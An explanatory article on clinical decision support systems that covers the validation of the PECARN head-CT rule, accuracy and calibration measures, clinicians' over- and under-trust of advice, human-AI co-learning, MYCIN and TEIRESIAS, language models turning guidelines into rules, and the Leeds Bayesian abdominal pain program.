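# Putting Clinicians' Knowledge into a Testable Decision Support System: How Experts, Models and Data Correct One Another

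## What it means to put clinical knowledge into a system that can be tested

A clinical decision support system is software that uses a patient's data to advise a clinician about that patient. Doctors and programmers have built such systems since the 1970s, some to suggest a diagnosis, others to estimate a risk or warn about a drug. The knowledge in them comes from experts, past patients' records, or both. In each case, someone has to put that knowledge into a form that a computer can apply and that a test can prove wrong.

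Every day, emergency doctors judge that a particular child needs a head scan. Computed tomography (CT) detects brain injuries very accurately, but it exposes the child to radiation. *Validation of Prediction Rules for Computed Tomography Use in Children* (Ugalde, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that the risk of a later cancer may be as high as 1 in 960 head scans. It also reports that US emergency departments assess more than 650,000 children a year for blunt head injury and scan about half of them, and that fewer than one in ten of the scanned children has a brain injury on the images. So there is room for better advice. But the doctor's judgement can't be tested as it stands, because even if the scan shows no injury, the doctor can still say that the child needed it.

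### From a judgement to a rule

The Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN), an American research group, has turned this judgement into yes-or-no questions, six of them for children aged two or older. Is the child drowsy, confused or otherwise below the top score of 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, the standard bedside measure of consciousness? Did the child lose consciousness? Has the child vomited since the injury? Are there signs of a fracture at the base of the skull? Is the headache severe? Was the accident severe? If every answer is no, the child's risk is very low and PECARN advises that a scan is unnecessary. A child with even one yes answer is not in this very-low-risk group.

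Most of the work is in defining terms precisely. A severe headache is one that scores at least 8 out of 10. A fall counts as severe above five feet, or above three feet for a child under two, and for children under two a loss of consciousness counts only if it lasts at least five seconds. This precision matters because professionals often disagree about the same child. *Interobserver reliability and diagnostic accuracy of prehospital triage* gathers studies in which paramedics and emergency doctors each scored injured children on the coma scale. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from about 0.35 for children under three to 0.69 in the best study. If two people enter different answers for the same child, they will get different advice from the same rule, and a test will count that inconsistency as a fault in the rule.

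A test also needs a reference standard to compare the system's answers with. Ugalde and colleagues thought it unethical to scan every child for the sake of a study, so they used clinically important brain injury as the standard. An injury counted if the child died of it, had neurosurgery, spent more than 24 hours on a breathing tube, or stayed in hospital for two nights or more with an injury visible on CT. For children who went straight home, staff phoned or texted the family between one week and three months later, and searched the medical records if nobody answered. Doctors filled in the six answers before they saw any scan, because knowing about a bleed could change how they remembered the headache. The claim can fail this test, because a child with six "no" answers who later needs brain surgery counts against it.

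### The cycle from elicitation to use

MYCIN, the Leeds abdominal pain program, the oesophageal cancer network, the trauma bleeding network, BAIT, expert-augmented machine learning and HACHI differ in almost every way, but their builders all followed some version of the same cycle: elicit clinicians' knowledge, encode it, test it, compare disagreements, revise it and use it.

Elicitation is the structured questioning of experts to obtain facts, rules, probabilities or weights for a model. It is hard because experts cannot always put into words what they know, some of what they believe is wrong, and guidelines keep changing (Wang and Chen, 2024, *Towards Human-AI Mutual Learning*). Interviews also tend to yield themes, which a programmer cannot easily turn into numbers. Encoding therefore means choosing a form, such as an if-then rule or a table of probabilities, and settling whatever the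 experts left vague. The builders then test the result on patients whose outcomes they know.

Builders need clinical knowledge again when they examine disagreements between the system's answers and the reference standard. Suppose a child with six "no" answers turns out to have a serious bleed. The parent may have forgotten that the child had vomited, the list may lack a seventh question, or a cut-off may be too high. The reference standard may also be at fault, if the hospital kept the child for two nights out of caution. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and the builders cannot tell from the score alone which one applies. Bezemer, de Groot and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Human(e) Factor in Clinical Decision Support Systems* that health professionals should supply expert knowledge at every stage of design, and it seems at least as important at this stage as at the first. The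 builders then test the revised system, ideally on new patients, and put it into use, where new disagreements arise.

The systems differ in where their knowledge comes from. In a knowledge-based system, experts supply it, usually as if-then rules. Wang and Chen note that clinicians find the output of such systems easier to understand, but that the knowledge is difficult to keep up to date. In a data-driven system, an algorithm finds the relation between inputs and outcomes in past records. The builders don't have to interview experts, but the system is somewhat less transparent and robust. Hybrid systems draw on both sources. Wang and Chen describe a neural network for predicting low blood pressure during surgery, whose structure follows an anaesthesiologist's knowledge and whose parameters come from surgical data. In 2024 they had seen little progress on such combinations. *CDSS-RM* gives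 a reason to combine the two sources, since written rules fail when a disease presents unusually, while a very large archive may contain similar cases.

A system's form is a poor guide to whether it came from experts or from data. The PECARN questions look like a list a senior doctor might write from experience, but the network derived the rule from data on large cohorts of injured children.

### Measuring whether the advice is right

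Holmes, Kuppermann and colleagues (2024), in *PECARN prediction rules for CT imaging of children*, report the results of the test that Ugalde and colleagues had planned, at six hospitals in California and Texas. For the 14,352 children aged two and over, their figures imply this table:

| | Important brain injury | No important brain injury |
|---|---|---|
| At least one "yes" | 168 | 8,167 |
| All six "no" | 2 | 6,015 |

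Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system identifies, here 168 of 170, or 98.8%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it clears, here 6,015 of 14,182, or about 42%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who don't have the condition, here 6,015 of 6,017. Specificity and negative predictive value are easy to confuse. *Prediction strategies may reduce inappropriate CT scans for children and youth*, a news summary from NICHD, the US child health institute that funded the work, presents 6,015 of 6,017 as the proportion of uninjured children whom the rule correctly identified. That would be a specificity of nearly 100%, but more than half of the uninjured children had at least one "yes". The rule is good at ruling injury out, but a "yes" means little by itself, since only about 2% of the children who had one had an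 important injury. The two missed children went into hospital for observation and did not need neurosurgery.

Many systems produce a risk between 0 and 100% instead of a yes or no, so they need other measures. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two injured children get risks of 90% and 40%, and three uninjured children get 50%, 30% and 10%. The injured child has the higher risk in five of the six possible pairs of an injured and an uninjured child, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

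Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model assigns a 20% risk to 200 children and 40 of them have the injury, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 10 do, it overstates the risk fourfold. A model can rank patients very well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every risk in the example above, for instance, would leave the AUC at 0.83. Poor calibration matters a great deal to a doctor who scans patients above a fixed level of risk.

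All these figures depend on which patients the testers use. Builders make the model from training data and measure it on test data, which they keep separate. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) drew samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients from a trauma trial and fitted a model to each, using 14 predictors, ten of which were pure noise. Models fitted to the small samples and scored on their own training data had AUCs from 0.7 to just under 1, while a model built on all 20,207 patients had an AUC of 0.815. This is overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its sample that will not recur in other patients.

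The usual remedy is to split the records at random, say 700 children for training and 300 for testing. Collins and colleagues advise against this because, when there are few records, both sets end up too small. They prefer methods that reuse the data, such as dividing 1,000 children into five groups of 200, training on four groups, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each group has been the test group once.

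Even this only shows how a model does on patients like those it came from. External validation tests it on patients from a place or period that played no part in building it. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, say this is about whether the model works in other settings. According to *Italian guidelines on the assessment and management of pediatric head injury*, the head-scan rule's specificity in the older children was 58% in the original network's own test in 2009 and 48% at one American and one Italian hospital in 2014. In the 2024 results it works out at 42%. Sensitivity stayed at 97% or above throughout, so the rule remained safe but spared a smaller share of uninjured children a scan. Because results can vary like this with the patients and the time of the test, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) write in *TRIPOD+AI statement*,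 a guideline on how to report such studies, that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model".

### Following advice and setting it aside

A system with excellent figures can still do harm or do nothing, depending on how clinicians respond to it. Over-trust, which many researchers call automation bias, is following a system's advice when it is wrong. Under-trust is setting the advice aside when it is right. Imagine 200 pieces of yes-or-no advice, with these invented counts:

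| | Clinician followed it | Clinician set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 136 | 24 (under-trust) |
| Advice was wrong | 14 (over-trust) | 26 |

The clinicians followed 14 of the system's 40 wrong recommendations, an over-trust rate of 35%, and rejected 24 of its 160 right ones, an under-trust rate of 15%. They were right 162 times, accepting 136 right recommendations and rejecting 26 wrong ones, while the system alone would have been right 160 times. The gain was only two decisions because the 24 right recommendations they rejected nearly offset the 26 errors they caught.

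Hospitals can easily count how often staff accept advice, here 150 times in 200, or 75%. The acceptance rate alone is not very informative, because clinicians who accepted three-quarters of the advice at random would have the same rate but make only 130 right decisions. The "followed" column also includes doctors who had already reached the same conclusion, so the table doesn't show whether the advice influenced decisions. To find out what the advice changed, researchers have to record each doctor's opinion before the advice appears.

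### Co-learning

In human-machine co-learning, people change what they know or do in response to a system they work with, and the system changes in response to them. For example, clinicians learn about the system as they get better at telling its good advice from bad, and their objections can lead to changes in the system.

The idea of co-learning comes mostly from research on robots and software agents. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, trace it to a 2002 study in which a person and an on-screen agent played a game of guessing each other's state of mind. They date the term to 2015 and a Japanese project on a "co-learning system for human and machines". According to the project's entry in KAKEN, a database of Japanese research grants, the method was meant to keep people who rely on AI from losing their own abilities, a concern doctors will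 recognise. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Human-AI Co-Learning for Data-Driven AI*, proposed a framework of mutual understanding, mutual benefit and mutual growth. Kumar and colleagues credit the term's popularity to van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx (2021), who in *Becoming Team Members* describe partners alternating between two stages, first adapting to the task and to each other, then communicating to keep up the behaviour that worked. Many researchers still treat "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" as the same thing.

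*Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams* (van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether co-learning helps a team do better work, using 45 participants and a simulated earthquake. Each participant steered a rescue worker around a village on a laptop, while a program steered a robot partner, and together they had to bring victims to a command post. The experimenters gave each side knowledge that the other lacked. Participants knew that mud slows movement and that a badly wounded victim must be carried by two. The robot's program had information about approaching earthquakes, which called for shelter in a doorway, and about jammed doors that only two could clear.

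One group had to learn from the robot's behaviour alone. In the other group, a participant who did not react when the robot stopped in a doorway received a chat message explaining why it had stopped, then an instruction to take shelter, and finally a question from headquarters about what the robot was doing. Participants in this group could also explain things to the robot or give it instructions.

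These designed exchanges improved understanding. Afterwards, 18 of 23 participants in the second group could say how to tell that an earthquake was coming, compared with 8 of 22 in the first. The second group's average team performance was better on several measures, but only one difference was statistically significant: they were in the open less often when an earthquake struck. That is also the measure closest to what the messages taught. Ratings of how smoothly the collaboration went did not differ, and the second group reported more mental effort. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that longer training might turn the understanding into better performance, which is possible but can't be shown in a single session. Every team finished and saved every victim, so the number of victims saved could not distinguish the groups. Still, Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues (2022), in *Design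 patterns for human-AI co-learning*, also found better understanding but no effect on team performance in an earlier version of the task, where a hidden experimenter played the robot.

Despite its title, the 2025 experiment studied only the human's learning. The programmers had scripted the robot's learning in advance, so that it began to avoid mud once someone told it to. Van Zoelen (2025), in *Human-Machine Co-Learning*, observes that studies of adaptation tend to look at either the person or the machine and miss how the two processes interact.

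Clinical systems have the same gap. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) contrasts a static "train then deploy" pipeline with a process in which users' feedback keeps altering the model. Most clinical systems are static, so a doctor's override does not change the program by itself. Developers have to hear about the disagreement, work out its cause, change a rule or a probability, and test the new version before anyone uses it. This is slow, and many disagreements presumably never reach them. But Holmes and colleagues found a sensitivity of 98.8% for six particular questions with particular cut-offs, and a program that altered its questions after every override would no longer be the one they tested and might also pick up the doctors' mistakes.

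## MYCIN: infection specialists' rules, corrected in dialogue with the program

Computer scientists and physicians at Stanford University began work in 1972 on MYCIN, a program that gave advice on antibiotics for patients with bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood) or meningitis. These patients often need treatment before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the doctor has to work out from early clues which organisms are likely and choose drugs that cover them. Infection specialists do this well, and the team wanted their knowledge to reach doctors who rarely see such cases. Even then, getting from a doctor's objection to a corrected rule was a long process, so one of the builders wrote a second program to shorten it.

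### Reasoning backwards from a question

The team stored the specialists' knowledge as if-then rules, eventually about 500 of them. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (van Melle, 1978) gives a typical one, Rule 036, in both computer code and English. Under this rule, if an organism is gram-negative (it does not hold the violet dye of the standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence (strength 0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

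MYCIN applied these rules backwards. To identify an organism, it collected every rule that concluded something about identity, including Rule 036, and checked each rule's conditions. If it lacked a value for a condition, such as the organism's shape, it made finding that value a new goal and collected the rules that could supply it. When no rule could, it printed a question for the doctor. If the doctor didn't know, MYCIN dropped the rule and went on to the next.

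In van Melle's sample consultation, the doctor typed answers to more than 50 questions about a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood. MYCIN listed four possible organisms and recommended gentamicin, which covers them all. At any question, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule MYCIN was trying to apply. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion. For example, MYCIN asked how the laboratory had prepared a blood culture in order to determine whether the organism was a contaminant. That helped determine whether the organism was causing disease, and therefore whether to treat it. Typing HOW listed the rules behind a conclusion MYCIN had already reached.

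### The certainty factor

The collaborating physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, seldom spoke in certainties. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the team's own account of the problem, they said that a finding "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it. So the team gave each such rule a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When two rules with factors *a* and *b* support the same conclusion, the combined factor is

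a + b(1 − a)

With 0.6 and 0.4, this gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The first rule leaves a doubt of 0.4, and the second removes 40% of that. The order makes no difference, and the total never goes above 1. Doubtful facts weaken a rule. Rule 036 contributes only 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 if the doctor is 0.7 sure that the organism is rod-shaped and certain of the other conditions. MYCIN ignored a rule if any of its conditions had a certainty of 0.2 or less.

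The result looks like a probability but isn't one, because the figures for an organism's rival identities can add up to more than 1. In one of van Melle's examples, the possible identities of a single organism include *E. coli* at 0.74, *Bacteroides* at 0.7 and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* at 0.4, and the seven highest figures add up to 2.49.

Formally, a certainty factor is the share of doubt about a diagnosis that the evidence removes. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that this measure can rank a less probable diagnosis above a more probable one. If evidence raises the probability of one diagnosis from 80% to 90% and of another from 20% to 80%, it removes half of the doubt about the first and three-quarters of the doubt about the second. The second diagnosis therefore ranks higher, with a factor of 0.75 against 0.5, although it is less probable.

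Adams also showed that the combining formula follows from ordinary probability theory if the findings are independent of each other, both among all patients and among those with the disease. But under that assumption, one finding's factor can severely limit another's. If one patient in 11 has the disease and the first finding has a factor of 0.7, the second can have a factor of no more than about 0.04. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, who devised the method, had not mentioned this limit.

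The team itself also objected that most factors mixed the likelihood of an organism with the danger of missing it. For a burned patient, the specialists gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. A low factor could also mean that the rule's author was unsure of the rule. This makes the factors very hard to check for calibration, since a 0.6 that is partly likelihood and partly caution does not correspond to any particular frequency.

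MYCIN originally gave too much weight to a single opposing rule. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the certainty of a hypothesis to 0.999, and then one opposing rule of 0.8 would cut it to 0.199, just low enough for MYCIN to ignore the hypothesis. In about 1977 the team changed the formula for conflicting evidence, which raised the result in the same case to about 0.99.

Choosing the numbers also caused arguments. In February 1976 Victor Yu, the physician writing the meningitis rules, was using many small factors, from 0.05 upwards, and expected them to add up to a conclusion. William Clancey, a student on the project, objected in an email that nobody had a feel for the difference between 0.05 and 0.1, and that findings whose factors added up might make no sense together in one patient. Jan Aikins, another member of the group, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule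 without disrupting Yu's rules. She also passed on a Stanford specialist's warning that experts on the East Coast would probably choose different numbers.

The exact values of the certainty factors mattered less in practice than this suggests. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded all the factors to coarser scales and reran ten meningitis cases. When the only values allowed were 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 (and their negatives), the list of suspected organisms changed in five cases, but the treatment changed in only one. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. One drug often covers many organisms, so MYCIN could still recommend the right drug when its factors were somewhat wrong. The method would be riskier in a field where one treatment doesn't cover so many possible diagnoses. Shortliffe later came to favour belief networks, also called Bayesian networks,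 which use actual probabilities. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman conclude that these networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

### Correcting a rule with TEIRESIAS

Normally a specialist who disagreed with MYCIN explained the point in English to a programmer, who turned it into code. Randall Davis wrote TEIRESIAS so that the specialist could make the correction without a programmer. He reasoned that experts find it hard to say in general what a program ought to know, but much easier to look at one case it got wrong, with all the rules it used, and say what is missing. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) prints a complete session from December 1975.

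MYCIN has concluded that a patient's blood infection is due to *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas*. The expert says that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that *Klebsiella* and a type of *Proteus* should be. TEIRESIAS starts with *Pseudomonas* and displays the rule that produced it, Rule 184. This rule gives weak support, 0.3, to *Pseudomonas* when the organism is a gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen and its broader category is unknown. The expert accepts the rule but says that it should not have applied here, because MYCIN should have identified the category as Enterobacteriaceae, a family of mostly gut bacteria.

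TEIRESIAS then displays the two rules that could have led to that category and marks the condition that failed in each. One requires an infection caught in hospital, and the other is for very young infants with meningitis. The expert finds both rules correct and agrees that neither fits this patient. So a rule must be missing, one that applies to this patient and concludes that the category is Enterobacteriaceae.

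The expert types a rule that requires the infection to be a primary bacteraemia and the culture to come from a normally sterile site. TEIRESIAS works mainly from keywords and turns these two conditions into four, some of them wrong. The expert identifies the errors, deletes the wrong line by mistake, restores it, and ends up with the two conditions he meant.

TEIRESIAS then checks the new rule against existing ones, using statistical summaries of which conditions tend to occur together in rules on a topic. Most rules about an organism's category that include the infection and the culture site also include where the organism entered the body, so TEIRESIAS suggests adding that condition, with the gut as the entry point. The expert accepts this but rejects a second suggestion, that the rule should also draw a conclusion about the organism's identity. TEIRESIAS tests the new rule for contradictions,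 prompts him for his reason for adding it, stores his answer with his name and the date, and reruns the case. The list is now *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*. The new rule corrected all three errors because another rule could now use the category to infer the two missing organisms.

The session is an impressive piece of debugging, but it was staged. Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule, and he played the expert himself, so this doesn't show whether a physician with no programming experience could have done the same. The summaries can catch oversights by showing whether a new rule resembles the old ones, but that resemblance isn't evidence that the rule is true. The detail about the gut came from the record of the patient whose case the rule had to fix, and the final test only reran that case, so a rule could pass all these checks and still be wrong for other patients.

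### The blinded evaluation

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, gave MYCIN a harder test. A physician who did not know the program's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. Seven Stanford physicians and a medical student prescribed treatment from written summaries, and the team entered the same summaries into MYCIN. Including the treatment the patients had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on meningitis, rated every prescription, so each prescriber received 80 ratings. The specialists did not know who had written which prescription, or that one prescriber was a computer program.

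| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases with a treatable organism left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

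MYCIN ranked first, but only two ratings ahead of the best faculty member, which suggests that it prescribed about as well as the specialists. Both MYCIN and the doctors who treated the patients covered every organism, but MYCIN used drugs more sparingly. In six of the ten cases, the doctors gave two or three drugs when one or none would have been enough.

Disagreement among the judges partly explains why the winning score was only 65%. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of the judges would have done, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and rated penicillin alone unacceptable. With judges this divided, nobody could have scored 100%. The study's main weakness is its small number of cases, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. It also used summaries in which a person had already picked out the relevant facts, which is a large part of the work at the bedside.

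Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care, and on this evidence the quality of its advice wasn't the reason. Yu and colleagues ended with questions they could not answer from the ratings: whether practising doctors would accept the program, whether it would improve their patients' care, what it would cost, and what its legal position would be. Having to type more than 50 answers per patient must also have deterred doctors, especially when a very sick patient was waiting.

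### What the rules left out

Clancey built a tutoring program, GUIDON, on the assumption that students could learn from the specialist's knowledge in MYCIN's rules. By 1979 GUIDON could discuss any case that MYCIN could solve, but one exchange made Clancey doubt the whole approach. *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes a student who suggested *Neisseria* as the cause of a 34-year-old's infection and gave the patient's age as a reason. GUIDON replied that the age was no evidence for *Neisseria*, although MYCIN had a rule linking it with ages 15 to 55. MYCIN had not yet established the rule's other conditions, and GUIDON could not tell that age was the part of the rule that pointed to *Neisseria*.

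In another rule, age served a different purpose. If the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic, *Diplococcus* is a possible cause. Only the alcoholism is evidence, and the age condition just stops MYCIN from asking whether a child drinks, but both conditions look the same in the code. The order of MYCIN's questions was also a poor guide to a doctor's thinking, because it partly reflected the order in which the authors had entered the rules. For example, MYCIN asked about alcohol and removal of the spleen, both relevant to *Diplococcus*, with three questions about other things in between.

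MYCIN's rules also left out the medical reasons behind them. One rule was against giving tetracycline to young children. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, explains that the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor needs to know this to judge when to break the rule, for example when tetracycline is the only drug available and the child may die without it.

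Davis had required experts to explain each new rule, after colleagues were astonished by old ones that seemed to make no sense. But the reason he stored in his own session was that MYCIN had failed to find the category, which had let Rule 184 go wrong. This explains why the repair was needed but gives no medical basis for the new rule. Asking the physicians later did not always help. When Clancey asked them to justify rules they believed and followed, they often could not, or slowly and tentatively offered reasons they had clearly not been using. Such knowledge may be good enough for treating patients, but it is hard to teach and hard to revise when the evidence changes.

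Clancey responded by redesigning MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which kept the method of diagnosis separate from the facts about diseases. To learn the method, he recorded Tim Beckett, a physician known as a good teacher, who told students to ask a few general questions before focusing on one diagnosis. Clancey mostly left the reasons behind the individual rules alone, calling them a "bottomless pit".

### Guidelines as code

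Much of the later work on if-then rules has started from published guidelines, in which committees have already written down what to do and often why. Arden Syntax was an early language for coding such advice, and hospitals have long used such rules to produce alerts, many of which doctors override. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) names Clinical Quality Language as the current standard, widely used in American programmes that measure the quality of care. According to the same paper, translating guidelines into code is still slow work for experts from several fields, who must turn ambiguous wording about which patients to exclude into strict logic.

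Language models can now write a first draft of the rules. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to convert British guidelines for pancreatic and lung cancer into rules. The model first listed the medical terms in the text, then the relations between them (a patient *has* a symptom, a doctor *offers* a scan), and finally wrote the rules. One rule reads, in effect, "offer a pancreatic CT scan if the patient has obstructive jaundice". Three clinicians compared each rule with the original guideline. Accuracy for the lung cancer guideline was only 54.8%, and a simpler, one-step prompt did about as well, at 58.2%. The pancreatic rules were more accurate, perhaps because all the worked examples in the prompt came from that guideline.

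The model mostly left things out, such as the word "urgent" or the instruction to do a scan *before* draining the bile duct. It rarely invented anything. Reviewers can easily miss these omissions, because a rule without "urgent" still looks complete.

Gupta and colleagues also ran the pancreatic rules on 20 invented patients. On average, 89% of the system's recommendations were right, but they covered only 77% of those the guideline called for. The same recommendation was missing for at least seven of the patients, and a TEIRESIAS-style trace could help explain why. Gupta and colleagues attributed most of the errors to the step in which the model extracted each patient's facts from the description. Their system also treats any fact missing from the record as false, whereas MYCIN distinguished "unknown" from "false". Real hospital records have many missing facts, so this difference could change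 the advice.

Extraction is also a weak point in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, drafted the rules. The researchers corrected the drafts using automatic audits, test cases and their own review, then froze them. A much smaller language model, Qwen3-8B, read the patient's record and passed the facts to the rules. On one set of guideline cases, the small model and the rules together reached the guideline's conclusion 96.3% of the time, compared with 83.2% when the small model applied the guideline by itself. On a second set, the gain was less than one percentage point, because the rules often left several options open and the small model still had to choose. When the small model had to extract the facts for staging lung cancers from full records, the stage was exactly right in only about 30% of cases. Fixed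 rules calculated the stage, but they couldn't correct facts the model had extracted wrongly. A larger model would presumably read the records better.

Errors can also arise when questions to a stored guideline are translated into queries. In *Comprehensive Modeling and Question Answering of Cancer Clinical Practice Guidelines using LLMs* (2025), a language model translated plain-English questions into database queries over a cancer guideline, and 39 of its 59 queries had no errors. Some of the others would not run, which at least makes the failure obvious. Others searched for wording that did not match the guideline, or followed its decision path for the wrong number of steps.

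Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert review will remain necessary, but they also see a use for the model's failures. A recommendation that the model can't translate may simply be vague, and the committee could rewrite it before publication. Van Melle reports that writing rules for MYCIN similarly helped some of its specialists organize their views and made them more consistent.

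## The Leeds abdominal pain program: clinicians' probabilities tested against patient records

MYCIN's certainty factors came from its specialists' judgement. While the Stanford team was writing its first rules, a group at the University of Leeds in England was building a program whose numbers came from counting patients. The group also ran the program on doctors' estimates of the same numbers to compare the two sources of knowledge.

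The surgeon Tim de Dombal led the work on acute abdominal pain (pain that began within the past week). Some of these patients need an operation within hours, but about half have "non-specific" pain, for which doctors find no serious cause and which usually passes. An inflamed appendix may burst, or perforate, if the surgeon waits too long, but operating too readily means removing healthy appendices.

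De Dombal's team chose abdominal pain partly because it made a good test. Seven diagnoses covered about 97% of the patients on the surgical ward, doctors diagnosed patients mostly from symptoms and a physical examination, and an operation often showed which diagnosis was correct.

### Bayes' theorem with two diagnoses and two symptoms

Bayes' theorem is a rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose a hospital has records of 100 earlier patients, with these invented numbers:

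| | Appendicitis | Non-specific pain |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients | 40 | 60 |
| Share with pain in the lower right abdomen | 80% | 30% |
| Share with rebound tenderness (pain when the doctor stops pressing) | 70% | 20% |

Before the examination, a new patient's chance of appendicitis is 40%. The doctor then finds both lower-right pain and rebound tenderness. Among the 40 earlier patients with appendicitis, we would expect 40 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 22.4 to have both. Among the 60 with non-specific pain, we would expect 60 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 3.6. So of every 26 patients who look like this one, 22.4 have appendicitis, and the chance rises to 86%. In symbols, for diagnoses A and N and findings s and t:

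P(A | s, t) = P(A) P(s | A) P(t | A) / [P(A) P(s | A) P(t | A) + P(N) P(s | N) P(t | N)]

An absent finding also changes the probability. If the patient has lower-right pain but no rebound tenderness, the products are 40 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 9.6 and 60 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 14.4, so the chance of appendicitis returns to 40%. The Leeds program did the same calculation for seven diagnoses and a much longer list of findings, and printed a probability for each diagnosis.

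Multiplying the shares like this assumes that the findings are independent given the disease, which means that among patients with appendicitis, those with lower-right pain are no more likely than the others to have rebound tenderness. This assumption is often false for real symptoms. In the extreme case, two findings always occur together, each with the shares 80% and 30%. The second adds no information, so the right answer is 32 out of 50, or 64%, but the program would count the same evidence twice and arrive at 83%. Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, note that the method is called "idiot's Bayes" because of this double counting.

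The name is a little unfair, because although double counting makes the probabilities too extreme, the same diagnosis often still ranks first, as it does here. In a later comparison on 1,270 patients with abdominal pain of suspected gynaecological origin, programs that allowed for links between findings (as a Bayesian network can) were not significantly more accurate than the simple method.

### Keeping only what doctors record alike

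When doctors record the same item differently, it makes the counts from earlier patients less reliable and puts wrong entries in new patients' forms. According to Hasman, in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, the team checked every item the program might use for variation between observers. They dropped the items that clinicians interpreted quite differently and wrote precise definitions for the rest.

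The surviving items went onto a structured form in plain English. The doctor filled in the form and a research assistant typed it into the computer, so the doctor didn't need to know anything about computing. De Dombal's team compared the program to a stethoscope, whose evidence a doctor is free to disregard.

So clinicians' knowledge still shaped the program, through the choice of diagnoses, findings and definitions. The team left only the numbers to the records.

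### The 1971 trial

For 11 months in 1971, the team followed all 304 suitable patients who came to one surgical unit at the General Infirmary in Leeds as emergencies. The program based its diagnosis on what the registrar (a surgeon in training) found when first examining each patient. The team withheld this diagnosis from the doctors treating the patient to avoid influencing them, and later compared the program's and the doctors' diagnoses with the final one.

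The program gave the highest probability to the correct diagnosis in 279 cases, or 91.8%. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 242, or 79.6%. Registrars were right 77.0% of the time and house surgeons, the most junior doctors, 72.2%. The registrars are the fairest comparison, since the program used their findings. The senior doctors often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer, which if anything gave them an advantage.

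The program could not have avoided ten of its 25 errors. Eight of those patients had a condition outside its list of diagnoses, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, and for the other two the doctors could not agree on what to enter. The program's advantage over the senior doctors was largest in diagnosing appendicitis, where it mattered most. It identified 84 of the 85 cases, while the senior doctors identified 75. It also misdiagnosed non-specific pain as appendicitis in six patients, while the senior doctors did so in 27.

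These are very impressive figures, though they come from one unit, in the hospital where the developers worked, and the developers did the scoring.

### Records against estimates

Collecting hundreds of case histories is slow, and some researchers at the time hoped to avoid it by asking experienced doctors for the probabilities. Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972) tested this approach in *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians*. They ran the program twice on each of 472 new patients, first with data from 600 earlier patients and then with probabilities that six clinicians had estimated. Both runs used Bayes' theorem, so a difference in accuracy would come from the probabilities.

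The program did significantly worse with the estimates, Hasman reports, and the team concluded that it still needed large surveys of real patients.

Doctors who see such patients every week are a poor source of probabilities partly because their estimates are often inconsistent with one another. In *Probabilistic reasoning and clinical decision making*, 84 doctors read about a patient with chest pain and estimated the probability of each possible diagnosis. Their totals, which can't sensibly exceed 100%, ranged from 44% to 290%, with a mean of 137%. Doctors' estimates of how common a disease is are also unreliable. When other researchers scored such estimates, figures from records scored better than 96% of the clinicians, and experience did not consistently help.

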